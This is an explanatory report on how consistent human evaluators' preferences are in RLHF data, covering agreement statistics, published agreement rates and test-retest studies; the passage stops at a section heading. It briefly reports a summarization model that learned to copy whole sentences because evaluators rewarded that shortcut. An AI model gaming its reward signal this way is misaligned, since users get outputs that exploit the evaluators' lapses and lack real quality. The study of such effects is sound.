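# How Stable Are Human Evaluators' Preferences? Agreement, Test-Retest Consistency and Drift in Preference Data

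## What does it mean for an evaluator's preference to be stable?

Preference data are records of people's choices between outputs of an AI system. A person reads a prompt and two answers, then says which answer is better. Developers of chat assistants collect these choices in bulk and train their models on them. Nobody can write down a rule for a good summary or a tactful letter, but most people can say which of two they like better, so the method suits work that has no answer key. Researchers seldom check whether people would make the same choice a month later. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, reported asking the same person twice.

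This report uses "evaluator" for anyone who makes these judgments, whether the literature calls them an annotator, labeler or rater. A "comparison" is one judgment of which of two or more outputs to the same prompt is best.

### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose a tenant asks a chat assistant to draft a reply to a landlord who wants 15 percent more rent. The assistant writes two letters. Letter A refuses the increase in four blunt sentences. Letter B is a page long, thanks the landlord and proposes a meeting. An evaluator picks A, and the dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the preferred letter and the rejected letter.

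A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of such records to score any output, so that the outputs people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The developer then uses those scores to train the assistant. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Humans take no part in this last stage, so any accidental pattern in the evaluators' judgments that the reward model has learned directly affects the assistant's training.

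The modern version goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which contractors compared one-to-two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds over each answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields six comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine. Comparisons taken from a single ranking can't contradict each other. If an evaluator ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking puts A above C even if the evaluator doesn't think A is better. Inconsistency can only appear when the same outputs are judged again.

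### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write rA and rB for the scores of the two outputs. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. With a one-point gap, the higher-scoring option has a 73 percent chance; with two points, 88 percent; and with three, 95 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

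The formula gives each output one fixed score and treats all remaining variation as chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the psychological model behind it, in which each option has a hidden value, the person perceives that value with random error, and the person picks whichever option seems to have the higher value at that moment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions, including that preferences are never circular and that it makes no difference which evaluator answered.

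That last assumption hides the difference between evaluators who change their own answers and evaluators who disagree with each other. Suppose 100 evaluators judge the rent letters once each and 75 choose A. The best-fitting gap is about 1.1 points, but two different groups could have produced it. In the first, every evaluator has a choice probability of 75 percent, meaning that they pick A over B with that probability on any given occasion. If asked again, more than a third of them will switch. In the second, 75 people always choose A and 25 always choose B, so nobody switches when asked again. In either group, two evaluators drawn at random agree about 62 percent of the time, and a reward model fitted to the pooled votes gives the same scores.

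Researchers know the formula is crude. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, typically because a different feature decides each comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the model as a local approximation rather than a description of what human values are really like. Some versions adjust the amount of chance but still treat the leftover variation as random. Christiano and colleagues assumed that evaluators answer at random 10 percent of the time, even when one clip is obviously better. Other versions multiply the gap by a "rationality coefficient". At zero, the evaluator chooses at random, and at high values the evaluator almost always picks the better output.

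Random labelling errors do fairly little harm if there are enough data. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise reversed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels, and the learning trend remained, with a slightly looser fit. But those errors matched the formula's assumptions, because they were equally likely to favour either of two equally good outputs. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, so more of them only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

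### Why it matters for training on intentions

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) aim to make AI agents behave as their users intend, and they assume that a model can learn those intentions accurately enough. Ouyang and colleagues adopted the same aim but conceded that their evaluators only infer what the user wanted and may be wrong. A model can learn an intention only if the intention stays stable for a while. The problem becomes more serious in the next step Leike and colleagues propose, in which AI systems help people judge outputs too complex for them to judge alone, for instance by summarizing a long document or checking part of it. Suppose an evaluator picks output A unaided and output B after reading an AI's critique. The critique may have revealed a real flaw or misled the evaluator, or the evaluator might have picked B on a second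 look anyway. A "shift" is a change in choice probability with a specific cause, such as the critique, and nobody can identify one without knowing how often people change their answers without help.

### Across people, across time, across context

*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes a reliable measurement in medical research as one that others can reproduce at another time, in another setting and with another rater. A measurement can be reproducible in one of these respects but not another. Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, judge the rent letters in March and again in May, and each time they see the pair twice, once with letter A on the left of the screen and once with it on the right.

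Preferences are not stable across people if Ana always picks the blunt letter and Ben always picks the polite one, in both months and on both layouts. They want different things from a letter, or perhaps they read the word "better" differently.

Preferences are unstable across time if both evaluators pick the blunt letter in March, whichever layout they see, and the polite one in May. They agree with each other both times, and the layout makes no difference, but their standards have shifted together, perhaps because they read 2,000 letters in between and grew tired of bluntness. A change like this, in a consistent direction over time, is called drift.

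Now suppose both evaluators always pick the letter on the left, in both March and May. As long as the layout stays the same, they agree with each other and with their own earlier choices. But their preferences are not stable across contexts, because swapping the letters would reverse every choice. A project that never swaps them would still record perfect agreement and consistency. This is a context effect, in which wording, order, response format or screen design changes the answer even though the outputs stay the same.

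Noise, the variation in one person's answers to the same item under the same conditions, can lower the score on all of these checks. An evaluator who is partly guessing will differ from colleagues, from their own earlier answers and from their answers on the other layout, so a low score on any one check may reflect noise alone.

Real data show the kinds separating too. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale. When a pair came back after a long delay with the responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point, yet different raters agreed only modestly. (These were similarity ratings, not preferences.)

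The terminology can mislead readers. Krippendorff, whose textbook on content analysis shaped the field, used "stability" only for a person's consistency with themselves and "reproducibility" for agreement between people, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) recounts. These are now usually called test-retest agreement and inter-annotator agreement. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) further divide consistency across contexts into consistency under rewording and consistency under reordering. They warn that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test while measuring something other than what the researchers intended. They also doubt that every unstable answer reflects a preference.

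### Putting a number on agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two sets of answers match. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines it for a whole pool of judges, as the probability that two randomly chosen judges agree on a randomly chosen question. The measure is simple but easy to misread, because two people who never look at the outputs will still agree some of the time.

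Cohen's kappa takes that luck out. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the standard definition, with Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same 100 pairs of letters:

| | Ben picks left | Ben picks right | Total |
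|---|---|---|---|
| Ana picks left | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Ana picks right | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 20 = 70 pairs, so Po is 0.70. Ana picks left 60 percent of the time and Ben 70 percent. If they answered independently at those rates, they would both pick left on 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 of the pairs and both pick right on 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, so Pe is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, about 0.35.

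If two evaluators still agree on 70 of 100 comparisons, but each picks the left option 85 times and all 70 agreements are on the left, the agreement expected by chance (Pe) rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to −0.18. They now agree slightly less often than they would be expected to if both chose at random with the same bias towards the left.

Kappa for comparisons also depends on how the researcher labels the choices, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the labels. "Left" and "right" are arbitrary labels. If the software shuffles the sides and evaluators ignore them, expected agreement is about 50 percent and kappa is twice the percent agreement minus one. If the researcher codes the same answers as "longer" and "shorter" instead, a shared liking for length raises expected agreement and lowers kappa.

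Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of evaluators, even if some skipped items, and on a graded scale it can count a one-point disagreement as less serious than a four-point one. Alpha calculates expected disagreement from everyone's pooled answers, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each evaluator's own distribution of answers. James calls the two equivalent for two evaluators with complete data, but they are only approximately equal. For the table above, alpha is 0.344 and kappa is 0.348.

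When evaluators give scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Its "consistency" form ignores a constant offset, while its "absolute agreement" form counts it as disagreement. Say Ana scores three letters 5, 6 and 7 in March, then 3, 4 and 5 in May. The consistency form gives 1 and the absolute form 0.33. According to *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019), a gap like that is a sign of systematic error. Here, the lower scores in May suggest that Ana has drifted towards severity. If she had compared the letters instead of scoring them, this drift wouldn't have shown, because the same letters would still win.

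### Two options, four options, ties

Evaluators agree by chance more often when they have fewer options. If the options are equally popular, chance agreement is 50 percent with two options and 25 percent with four. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an early language-model project whose researchers agreed with one another on about 60 percent of four-way choices. Corrected for chance, that agreement is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47. For two-way choices, 60 percent agreement would give a corrected value of only 0.20, and raw agreement would have to reach 73 percent to give 0.47.

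Ties complicate this, partly because researchers score them differently. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared pairs of research ideas written by language models. The first idea won 44.4 percent of the time, the second won 45.0 percent, and 10.6 percent were ties. If only exact matches count, random answers at those rates agree 41 percent of the time. The published baseline is 50.6 percent, which is the result if agreement gets half credit when one answer is a tie and the other picks a winner.

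Counting ties as a third answer can also sharply lower agreement. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models redraw scientific figures as slides, compared an automated judge with people. The two agreed on 72.4 percent of the cases where the person had picked a winner. When ties were included, agreement fell to between 51 and 53 percent, depending on how small a score gap counted as a tie for the judge. Chance agreement is lower with three answers, but that does not fully explain the drop. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.25 to 0.28, whereas 72.4 percent agreement on an even two-way choice would give about 0.45. The judge and the people also disagreed about which pairs were too close to call.

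Leaving out ties makes preferences look more stable than they are, because ties are more common when the choice is hard. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1 percent among the most closely matched models.

Some rating interfaces don't let evaluators mark a tie. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, contrasts a five-point scale that has "tie" in the middle with the eight-point scale used for early versions of the assistant Claude, where evaluators have to favor one response. If two evaluators share a clear preference on 60 of 100 pairs and see no difference on the other 40, they agree on all 100 when they can mark ties. Without that option, they have to guess on the 40 and agree on about 80 pairs in total.

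## How often do two evaluators prefer the same output?

When two evaluators compare the same two outputs, they pick the same one about three-quarters of the time. Most published agreement rates for two-way comparisons are between 63 and 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for random choices. The rate can vary by 15 percentage points or more, depending on how similar the outputs are, who the evaluators are and how much coaching they have had.

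### Summaries, 2019 and 2020

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on human choices. Kaufmann and colleagues' 60 percent figure comes from this early project. In one task the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful tone, and in another it summarized a Reddit post. Evaluators hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read four outputs at a time and picked the best. The team sent 5 percent of the queries to five different evaluators, and two of the authors also answered a sample of 100 of these queries.

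Pairs of hired evaluators chose the same continuation 38 percent of the time and the same summary 46 percent of the time. The two authors agreed with each other on 62 percent of the continuations and 61 percent of the summaries. Chance would give 25 percent. (The paper's main text presents 38 and 46 percent as the agreement between authors and hired evaluators, but its detailed table gives 44 and 38 percent for that.)

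Ziegler and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the task. Many of the four-way choices were between similar outputs from a single model, and often every option had something wrong with it. If one summary leaves out the main point and another gets a name wrong, the evaluator has to decide which fault is worse, and honest people will decide differently. Ziegler and colleagues struggled with this too. They suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary instead, because two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both exist.

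Carelessness may not fully explain the Reddit figures. The hired evaluators may also have shared a standard that Ziegler and colleagues never intended. If they had simply been less careful versions of the researchers, they would have agreed with the researchers more often than with each other. Instead, they agreed with the researchers 38 percent of the time and with each other 46 percent of the time. The margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance, but the trained model's behaviour also suggests a shared standard. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the post, and the hired evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96 percent of posts. The researchers suspected that evaluators were looking for copied sentences because that is a quick way to check that a summary is accurate.

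A year later, much of the same team returned to Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). This time evaluators compared two summaries instead of four, and the team put far more effort into selecting, training and supporting them. New evaluators received paid training, which showed them the researchers' choices and reasons for some comparisons. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading the post, evaluators wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which revealed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours and sometimes on video calls.

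On pairs of summaries from one mid-sized model, hired evaluators agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent (±4 points). Hired evaluators agreed with each other on 72 percent of the shared training comparisons.

It looks as if researchers had become better at agreeing, going from 61 percent in 2019 to 73 percent in 2020. But they were now choosing between two options instead of four. Correcting both figures for chance gives

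2019: (0.61 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.48

2020: (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

Hired evaluators' chance-corrected agreement with each other on Reddit summaries rose from 0.28 to 0.44, and their agreement with researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. Some of the increase may be because Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person had expressed indifference. The models and summaries were also different. But the researchers' agreement with each other barely changed despite the same differences, so the evaluators' training probably explains most of the increase.

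Hired evaluators agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. It could also be real, because coaching can teach evaluators a group's usual answers without the quirks of any one member. If each researcher independently gives the group's usual answer 84 percent of the time and departs from it the rest of the time, two researchers agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73 percent, of comparisons. An evaluator who gives the usual answer 90 percent of the time agrees with any one researcher on 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16, or 77 percent.

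### Chat assistants, 2022 and 2023

Ouyang and colleagues found that the evaluators whose rankings trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, even though the model had to handle whatever customers typed, including requests for stories, rewrites and factual answers. Corrected for chance, that agreement is about 0.45 if the 72.6 percent refers to pairs without ties.

A second group, who produced none of the training data, agreed on 77.3 percent of comparisons. This is surprising because Ouyang and colleagues had screened only the first group, for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful outputs. The two groups may have seen different material. The second group compared finished models, some much better than others, which makes choosing easier.

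Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models trained on some evaluators' choices could predict other people's. They divided their evaluators into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new evaluators' choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the evaluators they were trained on. The difference was small, although all the evaluators had come through the same hiring process.

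Agreement was lower in Anthropic's first large dataset of conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63 percent agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers on roughly 320 comparisons. Corrected for chance, the figure is 0.26, about half what Stiennon and colleagues found between researchers and hired evaluators. Anthropic had let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected them for the quality of their writing, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter them on agreement. The researchers called the result poor but suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the rest of the test data. But Anthropic had already dropped every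 comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have removed many of the closest calls.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) measured agreement with Gwet's AC2. Three evaluators judged each pair of responses on a seven-point scale, across more than 4,000 prompts, and AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which two models were being compared. Like kappa, AC2 corrects for chance agreement, but it estimates chance differently, so the two statistics can give very different values for the same judgments.

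With two options, if evaluators pick the left output a share π of the time on average, Gwet's formula puts expected agreement at 2π(1 − π). In the earlier case, Ana and Ben each pick the left letter 85 times out of 100 and agree on 70 pairs, which gives a Cohen's kappa of −0.18. Gwet's expected agreement is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, so the corrected value is (0.70 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.255), or 0.60. For the same answers, Cohen's kappa is slightly below chance and Gwet's statistic is well above it, so Meta's 0.37 to 0.55 can't safely be compared with the 0.46 from OpenAI's summaries.

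Even the same statistic is hard to compare across tasks. In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), which tests assistants that adapt to how much the user knows, people rated finished conversations for factual accuracy, comprehensibility and satisfaction. Their agreement, measured by AC2, ranged from 0.52 to 0.87. That is higher than Meta's range, but rating a conversation's comprehensibility is a different task from choosing the more helpful of two answers.

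### How close the two outputs are

Much of the variation in agreement comes from the outputs being compared. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, in which both summaries came from the same trained model with a lot of randomness in its wording. They agreed about 80 percent of the time on the easiest comparisons, between an earlier model's summary and a human-written one. For hired evaluators, agreement ranged from 65 to 85 percent, but that range reflects both the difficulty of the comparison and the skill of the evaluator.

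The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern. If both evaluators see the same gap in quality, each picks the better output with probability p, and they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A gap of zero gives 50 percent agreement, one point gives 61 percent, two points 79 percent and three points 91 percent. A gap that grows from about 1.2 points to about 2.1 would produce the researchers' range of 65 to 80 percent, even if the evaluators themselves stayed the same.

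*Llama 2* also reports that evaluators agreed more often when the two responses were more distinct. Agreement was at the low end of its range when Meta's largest chat model was compared with ChatGPT, where 31.5 percent of comparisons were ties and neither model clearly won. It was at the high end when a Meta model was compared with the much weaker Falcon. Meta's helpfulness reward model showed a similar pattern when it predicted which response evaluators had chosen. It was right on 80.7 percent of the choices they had marked "significantly better" and 54.7 percent of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", which is close to guessing. These two figures measure a model's agreement with people rather than agreement between people.

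A project can raise its agreement rate, on purpose or not, by choosing easier pairs. Meta sampled its two responses from different versions of its model and varied the randomness settings to get diverse data. Ziegler and colleagues drew many of their options from a single model, so their evaluators would have agreed less often than Meta's even if both projects had used the same people. *TaP* (2025) describes an automated way of generating preference data. In its study, people judged responses from two different language models to 300 prompts. They agreed nearly 80 percent of the time, which the paper contrasts with a range of 60 to 75 percent. Evaluators may have improved, or the two models may have been easy to tell apart.

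Comparing outputs could become harder as models improve. Anthropic's researchers found that their reward model became less accurate when they raised the minimum score that both responses in a comparison had to meet. They suggested that telling two sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, that the dataset had few excellent answers to learn from, and that two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. The first and third reasons also apply to human evaluators.

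### When one evaluator says "tie" and the other doesn't

Two careful people can have nearly the same opinions and still get a poor agreement score if one of them is more willing to call a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several AI agents debate to produce a research proposal. Two language technology researchers ranked its proposals against those of three other systems on ten topics, using five criteria and allowing ties, which gave 150 pairwise judgments per person.

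The two researchers gave the same answer on 44 percent of the judgments. On another 46 percent, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. They picked opposite winners on only 10 percent, so Ma and colleagues report 90 percent "non-contradiction". Most of the disagreements over ties came from one researcher, who called a tie on 30 to 83 percent of the judgments, depending on the criterion, while the other never went above 17 percent. On clarity, they gave the same answer only 20 percent of the time but never picked opposite winners.

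Neither figure is a fair summary by itself. An evaluator who answers "tie" to everything would reach 100 percent non-contradiction with anybody. If one person calls a tie half the time and another 10 percent of the time, and both otherwise choose at random, they pick opposite winners on 22.5 percent of pairs. By chance alone, they therefore reach 77.5 percent non-contradiction and 27.5 percent exact agreement. On a scale where 0 is this chance level and 1 is the maximum, the two researchers' non-contradiction is about 0.56 and their exact agreement about 0.23. Both values are rough and probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tended to favour the same system and would have agreed by chance more often than this calculation assumes.

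The sample was also small. With only ten topics, the 95 percent interval for exact agreement runs from 30 to 58 percent.

### Experts and laypeople

In some studies, experts agree more. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had people rate replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to distressed Reddit posts. They rated how much each reply soothed the poster, offered another way of seeing the situation, and endorsed the poster's own account, for instance by agreeing that a relative had behaved selfishly. These ratings measure what a reply does, not which reply is better.

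Two expert raters from a professional counselling program reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 on soothing, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsement. For 94 members of the public, the intraclass correlation between single raters was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 on the same measures. The two statistics behave similarly on graded scales, so most of the difference is probably real, but the study design also favoured the experts. Both experts rated all 60 replies in their set, so each could settle into a consistent way of using the scale, whereas each layperson saw only three replies. The experts' kappa for endorsement is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

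Members of the public disagreed about endorsement, and their majority vote missed 12 of the 30 cases that both experts had marked. They also rated replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as replies in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement and less reframing. Evaluators can't take a feature into account if they don't notice it, so a preference dataset built from these people's choices would contain little information about that feature.

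But expertise doesn't always help. The researchers who ranked proposals for Ma and colleagues were specialists and had chosen topics they knew, yet they agreed on fewer than half of their judgments. OpenAI's researchers agreed on summaries no more often than the people they had trained. The counsellors shared a professional vocabulary and used a detailed rubric, first marking each of nine named behaviours as present or absent. That may explain their agreement better than any general skill at judging text.

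### Averaging over several raters

The highest figure is an intraclass correlation of 0.996, from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026). Nine people scored 300 answers from a small version of GPT-2 on a scale from 0 to 100. But the correlation estimates how closely the nine people's average score would match the average of nine other people, and averages are much steadier than individual scores.

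A standard formula, known as Spearman-Brown, links the two. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the mean of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The laypeople in the emotional-support study had a single-rater value of 0.27 for soothing. Averaging the ratings of three laypeople would give 0.53, and averaging nine would give 0.77, even if individuals agreed with each other no more than before. The effect appears in Chi and colleagues' data, where the lay average for soothing matched the expert average at 0.53.

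In Tiwari's case averaging made little difference, because the individual raters already agreed almost perfectly. The average correlation between any two of them was 0.967, far higher than any other reported here for single raters, and the formula gives 0.996 for nine raters. The model was tiny, with 124 million parameters, so its answers may have been plainly right or plainly wrong, which would make them easy to score alike.

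*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants leave people in control of their own decisions, had a more typical result. In it, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses, with about five ratings per response. One person's ratings agreed with the average of the others' at an alpha of only 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 agreed with the human average at 0.58. The researchers tended to agree with o3 when they examined cases where it and the crowdworkers differed, and suggested that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time. So the average of several people's ratings can be a usable target even when each person's ratings match it poorly.

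For preference data, the agreement rate for a single evaluator is usually the relevant one. Stiennon and colleagues knew that the majority answer of three evaluators matched their own more often, but they normally collected one answer per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons with the same effort. Training a reward model on these answers then averages them to some extent. Anthropic's largest reward model was trained only on crowdworkers' preferences, but it agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

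### The figures side by side

The last column shows agreement corrected for chance, assuming that all options are equally popular and that two-way choices have no ties. It is blank where the published figure is already corrected or where ties make these assumptions unreasonable.

| Source | Task | Options | Who is compared | Published figure | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Cheerful continuation | 4 | Hired evaluators | 38% | 0.17 |
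| | | | Authors | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 4 | Hired evaluators | 46% | 0.28 |
| | | | Authors | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 2 | Hired evaluators and researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| | | | Researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Customer requests | Rankings of 4 to 9 | Training evaluators | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | | | Second group | 77.3% | 0.55 |
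| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Conversations | 2 | Crowdworkers and researchers | 63% | 0.26 |
| *Llama 2* | Helpfulness | 7-point scale | Three evaluators per pair | AC2 0.37–0.55 | |
| *TaP* | Responses from two models | 2 | Human evaluators | Nearly 80% | About 0.60 |
| Ma and colleagues | Research proposals | 2 and tie | Two researchers | 44% exact, 90% non-contradiction | |
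| Chi and colleagues | Emotional support | Ratings, 0 to 4 | Two trained counsellors | Kappa 0.40–0.80 | |
| | | | Laypeople, singly | Intraclass correlation 0.08–0.27 | |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Support for user control | Ratings | One crowdworker and the average of the others | Alpha 0.32 | |
| Tiwari | Answers from small GPT-2 | Ratings, 0 to 100 | Average of nine people | Intraclass correlation 0.996 | |

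### Agreement that comes from selection and training

In the rent letter example, one group has 75 evaluators who always choose the blunt letter and 25 who always choose the polite one, so two of them agree about 62 percent of the time. If the developer likes blunt letters and keeps only the evaluators whose test answers match the developer's own, agreement rises to 100 percent. It rises because the 25 people who like polite letters were removed, not because anyone changed their mind or became more careful. The dataset contains no record of those 25 people.

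Real projects do something similar but milder. Stiennon and colleagues hired evaluators who agreed with the researchers, showed them the cases where they had disagreed with others, and fired the lowest performers. Scale AI, working for Ziegler and colleagues, mixed in test questions on which several trusted evaluators had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Anthropic did neither, and its agreement rate was 63 percent. Because Anthropic made much less effort than OpenAI to align its evaluators' preferences, this figure doesn't show that its crowdworkers had less stable preferences than OpenAI's evaluators.

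Agreement in *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, rose over two months from 60–70 percent to 88–92 percent. Seventy full-time crowdworkers labelled whether answers to risky questions were harmful. At first they and the researchers disagreed about basic matters, such as whether a factually wrong answer could be harmless and how an assistant should talk about gun control or marijuana legalization. The researchers decided that their criteria were too simple and changed them, which raised agreement in quality checks by about 15 percent. They also rejected any batch with less than 90 percent agreement.

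Some of that was surely real improvement, since vague instructions lead people to answer different questions. But on gun control, a crowdworker who comes to agree with the researchers has mostly learned their policy, so the final 90 percent measures how well people apply that policy. Another team with a different policy could also reach 90 percent, and the two datasets would contradict each other.

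Discussion also raises agreement. When OpenAI's researchers talked over their comparisons of summaries, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. Most of their disagreements may have come from one person overlooking something that a colleague could point out, or people may have given way to each other. Either way, the answers are no longer independent, so the 95 percent isn't directly comparable to the 73 percent.

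High agreement also doesn't show that people are judging the right thing. The evaluators who preferred copied summaries on 96 percent of posts were nearly unanimous, but the researchers thought they were wrong. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links, including broken ones, because few of them checked the links.

Removing disagreement doesn't necessarily make the data more useful either. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model did not improve when they left out the evaluators who agreed least with others, and it got worse when they left out answers given with low confidence. Those answers were less informative than the confident ones but still useful.

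In newer datasets, more steps of the collection process push evaluators toward agreement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators checked each preference pair using a written guideline that a language model had drafted and people could edit. They could also consult search engines and leading AI assistants, but had to make the final judgment themselves. In a later stage without human evaluators, the team kept pairs without further checking if its reward model already scored them with high confidence. Two evaluators in the human stage may agree because the better answer is obvious to both, or because both read the same guideline and asked the same assistant.

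## Does the same evaluator give the same answer twice?

Evaluators do not reliably give the same answer twice. When ten people compared the same pairs of chat replies twice, three days apart, they picked the same reply 68 percent of the time. Many agreement rates between different people are higher, although the material was different and the sample of ten was tiny. Researchers who measured both kinds of agreement on the same items found that people agree with themselves more than with others, but sometimes only slightly more.

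### How a test-retest study works

To measure test-retest agreement, a researcher shuffles repeats of some items in among new ones and hides the evaluator's first answers. The measure is the share of repeated items that get the same answer both times, or that share corrected for chance agreement.

Memory can inflate test-retest agreement, because an evaluator who recognizes a pair may repeat the earlier answer. Suppose Ana has a 75 percent chance of choosing the blunt rent letter. If she judges afresh each time, she matches her first answer 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent, of the time. If she remembers and repeats her answer on 40 percent of such pairs, her match rate rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.625, or 77.5 percent, even though her preference is no stronger.

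A longer interval between two answers weakens the evaluator's memory of the first but gives their standards time to change. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on language technology and found two papers that had varied the interval. In one, people matched words in a sentence to words in its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the interval grew from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, people rated items on a scale and contradicted themselves more as the interval grew from minutes to days. Fading memory or changing standards could explain both results.

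The researcher also has to decide whether to swap the two outputs when repeating a comparison. If the order stays the same, an evaluator who habitually picks the output on the left will look consistent. Swapping them avoids this, but then a changed answer could reflect position, ordinary noise or both.

Finally, the people who return for a second round may not be typical. In Abercrombie and colleagues' own experiment, only 16 of the 30 participants finished both rounds, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest.

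### Few preference datasets contain repeats

The count of 56 papers out of more than 80,000 comes from Abercrombie and colleagues' review, and even those papers provide little evidence about stability over time. Fifteen don't give enough information to work out the interval between repeated judgments, and most of the rest repeated items in the same session, when evaluators' memory of them is freshest. More than half are about machine translation. None of the 56 discusses the possibility that a changed answer might be valid or informative rather than a lapse in quality.

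Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice, so the data can't be used to measure how often people change their answers. PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, does contain some repeats. Cost is probably one reason repeats are rare, since a repeat takes as much of an evaluator's time as a new comparison but doesn't give the developer a judgment on a new pair of outputs.

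Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, complained that researchers had promoted pairwise choices for summarization and language modelling without evaluating how reliable they were. The exception they named was a translation study that two of them had worked on in 2018. The complaint is a little unfair to Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams, who published agreement rates between people, though those rates don't show whether any one person would have given the same answer again.

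### Translations judged twice

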